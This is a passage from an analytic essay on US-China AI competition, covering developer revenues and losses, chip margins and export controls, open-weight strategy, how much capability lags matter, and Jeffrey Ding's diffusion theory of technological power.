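The physical loop avoids several of these problems. A factory can run a small model on modest hardware, and a company can't get the factory's data just by having more web users. Luong describes a plant in Guangdong where AI checks products using high-definition cameras. The system reduced repairs by 20% and saves more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

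That is a good reason for the factory to use AI, but it isn't evidence that the data improved models elsewhere. Images of faults on one production line may be of little use on another, and they won't help a language model write better code. Companies also have reasons to keep such data to themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and were holding back its models. The Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published some of their training data, but American robotics companies can use it too.

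Using data from deployed products to improve models should work best when one company makes the product, collects the data and trains the model. Huawei says it already works this way in smartphones and driver assistance. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, calls this a "data flywheel" in Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026). A carmaker can use its vehicles' recordings of difficult situations to improve the next version of its software, even if it doesn't have the best chatbot.

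The value of a lead in capability therefore depends on the work. For spotting faulty parts, a small model trained on the right images may beat a frontier model that has never seen them. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work in agent systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. In software development, buyers still pay for capability, even when they choose a Chinese model. OpenRouter users spent more on software implementation with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model available, than with any other Chinese model, including DeepSeek's far more widely used V4.1 Flash.

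## Whether the suppliers make money, and whether they need to

Z.ai lost about two yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar in the third quarter, and investors were still discussing new funding that would value it at $1.25 trillion. Model developers lose money in both countries, but the American ones are far larger. Anthropic takes in more revenue in two days than Z.ai and MiniMax together did in six months. China's chip suppliers are in a better position because they can sell almost everything they make.

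### Which figures matter

Annualised revenue scales up a company's revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, but in October the company gave an annualised figure of about $50 billion. A growing company gets a higher figure by using its latest month rather than its latest quarter. The choice of method can change the figure a great deal. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the October figure was $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI had given investors a month earlier.

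Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. For a model developer, these are mostly the costs of running chips to answer users. Operating profit also subtracts the costs of research, training and administration. Net profit includes the effects of tax and financing as well, which can outweigh everything else. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months.

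A company can't spend its valuation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion, about 5% of the valuation. A high valuation helps a company only when it sells new shares, by letting it give up less ownership for the same money. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, as Cunningham notes, but that gain went to the shareholders and didn't pay for new factories.

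A company can pay for its next model or chip from the cash it holds, the cash its business produces and the money it can raise. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a cash balance of $1.32 billion and an adjusted loss of $293 million for the half-year. At that rate of loss, the cash would last about 27 months. Gross margin helps show whether growth will lengthen or shorten that period.

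### Results of the model developers

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Profit or loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–September | $17.0 billion | not disclosed | $0.57 billion operating loss | company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI | July–September | $10.0 billion | not disclosed | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | investor documents, reported by the press |
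| Z.ai | January–June | $142 million | 26% | $308 million net loss | company filing, unaudited |
| MiniMax | January–June | $117 million | 18% | $358 million net loss | company filing, unaudited |
| Moonshot | none published | | | | raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, reported by the press |
| DeepSeek | none published | | | | first outside funding round in July, reported by the press |

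The Anthropic figures come from the company's October filing to go public, which it updated a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives them in detail. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay; with that included, the company lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

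Anthropic's lead in revenue is partly due to accounting. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, so the difference could be large. The accounting difference doesn't affect the comparison of losses, because Anthropic records the cloud company's share as a cost.

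Audited annual results for 2025 are already out of date for companies growing this fast. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of $79 million, which the company exceeded in the first half of 2026 alone. Its net loss for 2025 was $1.87 billion, but its adjusted loss was $251 million. Much of the difference was again an accounting charge.

Z.ai's gross margin fell from 50% to 26% in a year, even though its online service, now its main business, became more profitable. Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, at a high margin. The online service now brings in 87% of revenue, and Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts its margin at 24.6%, up from about zero a year earlier. The overall margin fell because this lower-margin service grew 28-fold. Margins on installations have fallen as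 well. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), which uses Z.ai's older name, reports a drop from 66% to 49% in 2025, and Z.ai's results for the first half of 2026 imply about 38%.

Z.ai also says that since the start of 2026 its average price per token has doubled and its cost per token has fallen by 80%. If both changes had applied to the entire online service throughout the half-year, the gross margin would have been above 90%. Some of the changes probably came late in the period or after it, and the cost reduction may apply only to the cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips that Z.ai describes alongside it. The results for the second half of the year will show how much of the business benefited.

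### How a weaker chip can be profitable

In September, sellers in China were asking $35,000 for an Ascend 950DT, about three to four times the price at which it would match Nvidia's B300 on inference cost. Export controls have removed the competitor that would otherwise hold down Huawei's price.

Scarcity can quickly turn a chip company's losses into profits. Cambricon lost about 450 million yuan in 2024, then made a profit of about 1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was more than 40 times what it had been a year earlier. Scarcity doesn't guarantee a profit, though. Moore Threads, a smaller designer of graphics and AI chips, lost more than three times its revenue in 2024 because its sales were still far smaller than its research costs.

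Costly memory and failures in packaging reduce the margin. If the parts and assembly of one chip cost $c$, a share $y$ of the assembled chips work and each sells for $P$, then

$$\text{gross margin} = 1-\frac{c/y}{P}$$

Suppose the memory for a chip costs $5,000, its logic dies $300 and everything else $2,000, and a fifth of the chips fail during packaging. These costs are invented, but the failure rate is the one Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. Each working chip then costs $9,125, and the margin at a price of $20,000 is 54%. If the price of memory doubles, the cost rises to $15,375 and the margin drops to 23%. A company whose customers have no other supplier can pass on that increase, and if it charges $35,000, its margin recovers to 56%.

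Low yields at the chip factory cost Huawei much more in lost sales than in wasted silicon. If a wafer costs $10,000 and yields enough good dies for 32 chips, the logic in each chip costs about $310. A better factory that got 48 chips from the same wafer would save only about $100 per chip, but the 16 extra chips would bring in $320,000 at $20,000 each, provided Huawei could get memory for them.

The factory may earn much less than the chip designer. SMIC's gross margin was 18% in 2024, while Nvidia's was 75% in the financial year that ended in January 2025. SMIC's figure covers all its products, most of which are older and simpler than AI chips, so it doesn't show what SMIC earns on an Ascend. Memory makers should benefit more from the shortage. Cunningham reports that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, which gives CXMT more predictable income to fund its expansion.

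Huawei doesn't publish separate results for its Ascend chips. At prices quoted in 2026, the 950-series chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year would sell for roughly $13 billion to $20 billion. That estimate excludes the older 910C, and some of the money would go to resellers. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter to July alone. Huawei's chip business may be very profitable for its size, but Nvidia has far more to spend on its next generation of chips.

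### Whether loss-making suppliers must fall behind

A supplier that keeps losing money seems likely to fall behind. Each generation costs more to develop than the last, and investors eventually lose patience, after which only profits can pay for research.

Costs are rising. MiniMax's half-year research spending more than doubled from a year earlier, to $297 million, mainly because it rented more computing power for training. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in a single quarter. Extra post-training can delay some of the expense. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 another month of post-training, and reports that the new model completed over 50% more of the tasks in the company's own coding test. But Z.ai expects these gains to run out eventually, and is already training a larger base model.

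Investors are still willing to fund these companies. According to Cunningham, Moonshot's latest funding round attracted more money than it sought, and the company was already discussing another at a $50 billion valuation. DeepSeek paused a second round in July, reportedly because its founder was annoyed that someone had leaked a private talk with investors. MiniMax ended June with more cash than it had in December, despite its losses, because it had raised more than it spent.

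Z.ai is in a weaker position. It raised $555 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January (Mo and Chen, 2026), which would cover less than a year of losses at the rate of early 2026. J.P. Morgan analysts expect revenue of 5 billion yuan for 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (Mo and Baptista, 2026). To reach that revenue, Z.ai would have to bring in more than four times as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first. It will probably have to raise more money from investors before it makes a profit.

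A fall in the stock market would make that harder, but it would hurt some American developers too. OpenAI's adjusted loss in one quarter was 37 times MiniMax's over six months. A large Chinese technology company or a state fund could cover MiniMax's losses without much difficulty, but very few investors could cover OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, so for now it depends on private funding.

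Suppliers can also rely on profits from their other businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance has advertising income, as Google does in the United States. These companies can run a model at a loss for as long as they think it helps the rest of the group. Huawei can likewise support Ascend with profits from telecommunications equipment and phones.

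Chip companies also have state backing. The third phase of China's national chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). A government that wants an alternative to Nvidia for strategic reasons can keep funding chip companies even if the returns are poor. The money may be less effective than it looks, because it can also keep weak chip designers in business, and they compete with Huawei for scarce wafers and memory.

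Losses alone, then, don't stop a supplier from competing. How much it can spend matters more, and the gap there is very large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about 110 times MiniMax's cash balance. Anthropic has since raised another $81 billion.

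Even so, the American rule on rented chips currently holds Moonshot back more than a lack of money does. If developing a model like Kimi K3 costs five times as much as its $43 million final training run, Moonshot's $3.5 billion would pay for 16 such models, but raising more money wouldn't get the company around the rule.

### Whether cheap open models will ruin the closed developers

The opposite worry is that Chinese competition will make American developers unprofitable. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that models will become a commodity that buyers choose on price alone. If open-weight models remain good enough at a fraction of the cost, closed developers will have to cut their prices and will no longer be able to afford frontier research.

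There are some signs of this. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third, when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters.

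But 47% in three months is extremely fast growth, and $600 million is less than 4% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter while cutting its prices. Business customers, who can most easily switch to an open-weight model, now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and 金融界 reports that this part of the business doubled during the quarter.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%. The company blames this mainly on $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Sacra calculates that revenue was 1.72 times the company's spending on computing in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second. That puts third-quarter computing spending at about $9.9 billion, so roughly half of it went on short-term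 rentals. Anthropic seems to have been short of chips rather than customers, which would be surprising if its product were becoming a commodity.

The slowdown may also have had more to do with American competition than with Chinese models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The revenue figures can't show whether customers left Anthropic, or where they went.

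Revenue growth doesn't prove that selling closed models is a good business. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its loss, but the loss still increased by $800 million. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing, and would still owe that money if its prices collapsed. MiniMax reported no significant commitments of this kind in June, so it could cut back much more easily. A price collapse would therefore hurt the leaders most, even if their Chinese competitors caused it and were losing money themselves.

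So far, only older models have become commodities. A model as good as GPT-4 is now very cheap, but a closed developer can still charge a high price for work that no open-weight model can do yet. Open-weight models lag by about three months, so a cheaper model can soon do the same work, though many customers will take longer to switch. The leaders' profits therefore depend on releasing something better every few months, and would come under much more pressure if the lag shrank to a few weeks.

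### From open weights to paid access

Chinese developers face the same problem sooner, because other companies can sell a model as soon as its weights are published. Alibaba avoided this by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot waited 11 days after announcing Kimi K3 to publish its weights, and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Until then, customers could get the new models only through Moonshot. Large hosts of K3 still need a commercial agreement even though the weights are public.

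How much a developer gains by keeping a model's weights private depends on how many chips it has. Suppose customers would spend $100 million a year on a model, at a gross margin of 25%. A developer with enough chips to serve everyone could earn $25 million by keeping the model closed. If it has chips for only $40 million of that business, it earns $10 million whether the model is open or closed. By publishing the weights and charging other hosts a 10% fee on the remaining $60 million, it could earn another $6 million without buying more chips. This works only if the other hosts don't force it to lower its own prices. Alibaba, with a large cloud business, has more to gain from closing its models than a start-up that is short of chips.

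A closed model is also harder to sell abroad, because some customers will use a Chinese model only on their own computers or through a host they trust. That matters to MiniMax, which earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. Z.ai says it also stays open because wide distribution brings feedback from real work. The company still publishes its main models, but gives only verified security researchers access to their most sensitive hacking abilities.

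Some developers have raised prices instead of closing their models. Z.ai raised its prices by 30% in February and says it still gained customers. But in August, The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices to win business. That month Z.ai also launched GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says is better than GLM-5.2, at a tenth of the price.

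## How much the gaps matter for competitiveness

In May 2026 Anthropic urged the US government to aim for a lead of one to two years over China in AI. About two weeks later Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered that a new technology takes decades to change the balance of power, and that the country that uses it most widely gains the most. They disagree mostly about how quickly AI will transform research, business and war, and a three-month lag in models matters far more if that takes two years than if it takes twenty.

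### What a few months mean in task length

According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working hours, doubles about every four months. A model that lags by $L$ months can therefore handle tasks $2^{-L/4}$ times as long as the leader can.

| Lag | Share of the leader's task length | If the leader manages 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
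| 3 months | 59% | 9.5 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 8 hours |
| 8 months | 25% | 4 hours |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 2 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 15 minutes |

If the lag stays the same, the ratio between leader and follower does too, but the difference in hours grows. A leader at 16 hours and a follower at 8 would reach 128 and 64 hours a year later, increasing the difference from 8 hours to 64.

The result depends on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days for models since 2023, close to scaling01's figure, but 197 days over the whole record. At the slower pace, a follower three months behind could do tasks almost three-quarters as long as the leader's. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and that models do worse on messy work than on its tidy tests. Doubling the length of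 a task also doesn't necessarily double its value.

### Whether a lead in AI research compounds

In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company argues that a lead in chips can become a lasting lead in AI. The argument has three premises:

1. AI models do a growing share of the research that produces better models.
2. The developer with the best model and the most chips gains the most from this.
3. Rivals cannot copy the results fast enough to keep up.

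There is good evidence that models can do parts of AI research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut its own serving cost by 20%. In one demonstration Clark describes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a chip) that performed about as well as widely used tools or better. In another, it designed and checked a chip for a very small model in a single 48-hour run. Moonshot didn't say that it had used any of this to train K3. scaling01 ranks K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make experiments run faster on AI chips.

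These are engineering tasks, and they don't show how much research as a whole has sped up. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, gives the example of an OpenAI team of three engineers who set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around directing and monitoring it. Ding expects whole economies and armies to take much longer to adjust. A reader replied that Ding doesn't take seriously the chance that AI will improve massively in a short time. The OpenAI example also fits the reader's view, since AI was already writing all the code.

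Even if AI does speed up research, the lag will grow only if the follower can't make as much use of an equally good model as the leader can. Suppose AI raises the leader's pace by half, and the follower starts four months behind. If the follower gets the same boost once it has an equally good model, it will get the boost four months later and stay four months behind. If it never gets the boost, the lag will reach almost seven months after a year and keep growing.

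Chips are the most likely reason it couldn't. An AI system that does research needs chips both to run and to carry out its experiments, and Chinese developers have about a fifth as much computing power as American ones. Some people expect Chinese developers to make up for this with more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, so the side with more computing power should find more of them.

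So far, the followers have been catching up. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead in late 2022. The lead then shrank to months despite the export controls. Following takes fewer resources than leading, and K3 can write kernels well, which means a follower can soon have research tools similar to the leader's.

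Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says they kept up by getting around export controls and distilling American models. The November rule on rented chips and the new safeguards against distillation will test that explanation. If the lag clearly grows in 2027, the explanation will look stronger, but a growing lag wouldn't prove that AI research was compounding, because a chip shortage slows human researchers too. If the lag stays the same, published research and Chinese talent probably matter more than Anthropic suggests.

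### When a good-enough model is enough

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, expects the AI model market to resemble the smartphone market. He says in Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models* that Apple may earn more profit than all Android phone makers combined, but that far more people use Android. Closed American models could similarly earn the most money while open models, many of them Chinese, reach the most people.

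This assumes that most work doesn't need the best model, and some buyers agree. Chan and O'Brien (2026) report on American developers who are happy to use "good enough" Chinese models. Axios argued after K3's launch that many companies and governments may prefer a model near the frontier if it costs less and they can run it themselves.

Lee also assumes that Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones. That is out of date for the strongest models, since K3 cost only 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. Small American models now also compete among cheap models. Most people could end up using a good-enough model that isn't Chinese.

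Phones are also an imperfect comparison, because a cheap Android phone can run most of the apps that an iPhone can, whereas the best AI model can finish jobs that a weaker one can't. Customers pay heavily for that extra ability, and Anthropic takes in far more revenue than Z.ai or MiniMax. Some of the difference may reflect trust, habit and a bigger sales force. But OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, and they still spent more on Claude Opus 5.5 for software work than on any other model.

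Lee accepts that companies will pay a lot for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the revenue will fund more computing power and better models. Lee compares this to how Windows stayed dominant, with income from each version funding the next. If that happens in AI, the most profitable developers will be the hardest to catch, however many people use the cheaper models.

A small lead in capability can decide whether a long job succeeds, even if it hardly matters for a single question. If a job has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, its chance of getting them all right is $p^n$. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without error 37% of the time. At 98%, the figure is 13%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller.

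| Kind of work | What a slightly better model changes | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, simple translations, data extraction | Very little, because both models usually succeed | The cheapest adequate model |
| Code with good automatic tests | The number of retries | The lowest cost per completed task |
| Work that a person must check and repair | The amount of staff time | Often the better model |
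| Long jobs in which errors build up | Whether the job gets finished | Usually the better model |
| Finding a software flaw before a rival does | Who gets there first | The best model available |

Graylin's claim that 98% of customers won't pay many times more for a slightly better model is plausible for the first two rows but much less convincing for the last two.

### Months in cyber and military use

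In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months can matter. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview helped the Firefox browser's developers fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Six and a half months after Anthropic announced that model, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches the later Mythos 5 at hacking. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and organisations that repaired their software in the meantime are better protected against attackers who use it.

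Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into important American systems. Ding thinks this is partly valid, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require developers to share what their models find. But it's unclear whom the rules cover, and Ding isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Either way, the first few months with a new model are valuable, because attackers can use that time to find flaws and defenders can use it to fix them.

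The argument that the gaps matter militarily is weaker. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new ability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, "in weeks, not years", and that the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models for this purpose. Ding replies that the claim rests on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that AI's role in drones has been exaggerated. Electricity, by comparison, took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

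Both could be right about different parts of the process. An army that already has thousands of connected drones might install new software within weeks, but buying the drones, training the crews and changing how units fight takes years. If that takes three years, a three-month lag in models adds only a twelfth to the delay. In a long war, the number of chips could matter more than the model, because chips limit how many copies a country can run and how fast, as scaling01 points out.

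### Weaker chips at home or better ones from abroad

China also has to decide how much to rely on American chips that Washington could cut off. For inference, one Nvidia chip does the work of about four of Huawei's Ascend chips. If China could buy the same number of chips each year from either company, it would get about as much computing power from two and a half years of Nvidia purchases as from ten years of Huawei purchases. Over a decade, choosing Nvidia would leave China with less only if Washington stopped the sales within roughly the first two and a half years.

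That calculation leaves out when the sales would stop, which would probably be in a crisis, when the country most needed new chips. Huawei's software also improves when developers use it for difficult jobs, so a country that had bought only from Nvidia might have no good alternative.

A country can buy both American and Chinese chips. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. But Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the H200, so officials seem to value independence more than this executive does.

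Lee advises most other countries to take an open-weight model and continue training it to suit their own language, values and laws. That costs a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million for training a model from scratch. They would still depend on foreign developers for the next version, but nobody could switch off the one they had.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that the country that gains the most power is the one that spreads such a technology most widely, even if another country leads in inventing it. This spread is called diffusion. It depends on having many engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory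 to Hegemony?* (2024) summarises the three main historical cases:

- In Britain between about 1780 and 1840, productivity took off only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Ding credits the spread of machinery and factories, and a growing supply of skilled mechanics and engineers.
- Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain and Germany by spreading electricity, interchangeable parts and other methods through its whole economy. Germany had the more celebrated chemical industry.
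- In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

By this reasoning, a lag of a few months in models hardly matters. If AI takes ten years to spread through an economy, starting three months late adds 2.5% to the time. The shortage of chips could matter more, because running AI throughout an economy takes many chips. Small models would reduce that problem in factories.

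Luong expects China to benefit from diffusion, but Ding doesn't. Ding told UBS in 2026 that it would be "very surprising" for China to lead, because its businesses are behind in cloud computing and digital record-keeping and are less willing to pay for AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) are also pessimistic, citing weak demand and persistent deflation.

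In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that the theory in Ding's book explains the past but gives little guidance for the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that patents give an early indication, since researchers can use them to count how many fields use a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know exactly which institutions spread a technology well, because otherwise one can always call a country's institutions effective after the technology has spread. Ding concedes that the book doesn't specify this.

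David Kang argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whereas China has four times as many people as the United States and needs only a quarter of its output per person to match the size of its economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's economy reached 71% of the American economy's size in the early 1990s, and China's is now about 65%.

The same disagreement affects how one reads the figures on AI use. China probably has more AI users than the United States, but a smaller share of its people use AI. Which country is ahead depends on whether the size of the market matters more than how thoroughly an economy has adopted AI.

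A bigger problem for the theory is that AI, unlike steam engines, may be able to help spread itself, a possibility Wei and Solingen also raise. If AI agents can connect a company's records, write its software and train its staff, adoption could take years instead of decades. Three historical cases can't rule that out. Faster diffusion wouldn't necessarily favour the country with the best model, though. Even Anthropic, which considers model capability most important, accepts that China could overcome a weaker model by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

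### What Chinese developers and officials say about the gap

Many Chinese leaders say they are not trying to win a race to build the best model. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, called AI a "long marathon" without a winner, in which the speed of adoption matters most (Telecomlive, *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says*). Lee says the great majority of Chinese companies look for what they can do very well with the chips they have, rather than trying to beat Anthropic or OpenAI. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026).

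Chinese developers admit that the chip shortage hurts them, even though the side that is behind has an incentive to say that being first doesn't matter. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anthropic says that executives at other leading Chinese developers fear falling further behind.

Chinese officials and media are more defiant. Beijing called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", DW reported in July. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) described American alarm at Chinese models as "something close to panic". Developers who want more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, and officials have a reason to suggest that the controls have failed. The developers are more believable about the shortage, because high chip prices and Huawei's unfilled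 orders support their claim.

### The dispute over selling chips to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said of the prospect of advanced chips reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Huang has long favoured legal sales, on the argument that the United States gains if Chinese developers build on American technology and that export controls push them towards Huawei.

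Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for strict controls on the grounds that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the only major American advantage left.

| Fact | Case for controls | Case for selling |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | The controls work, and Huawei can't fill the gap | Nvidia can still win customers back while Huawei is weak |
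| Chinese models are only months behind | More chips would help them close the gap | The controls cost American companies sales without stopping China |
| Chinese developers are improving Huawei's software | Good software can't replace missing chips | Each year without Nvidia makes Huawei a better alternative |

The biggest risk of selling is that China could gain a lot of computing power at once. If four Chinese technology companies shared the three million H200s in the council's scenario, each could build a data centre with 750,000 chips. Each data centre would have about nine times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus and two-thirds that of Colossus 2. McGuire also warns that Chinese companies could start building large data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies there.

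So far, China has bought very few H200s. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington then allowed the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing may be holding out for something better, or it may prefer to do without American chips, in which case permission to sell them matters less than either side in Washington assumes.

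Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would not weaken Huawei much at first, because Huawei can already sell nearly every chip it makes. The imports would mostly add to China's total chip supply. Over time they could lower Huawei's prices and give developers less reason to improve its software. Nvidia would gain much sooner, because before the controls it earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China.

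Selling chips to China therefore helps Chinese developers immediately and might slow Huawei later, while export controls do the reverse. Ding warns that controls could speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry and encourage suppliers to reorganise so that future controls can't reach them. These risks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to affect national power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, so for the rest of this decade the main harm to the United States from the controls will probably be lost sales. If the controls help create a strong competitor to Nvidia, its effects will probably come in the 2030s.
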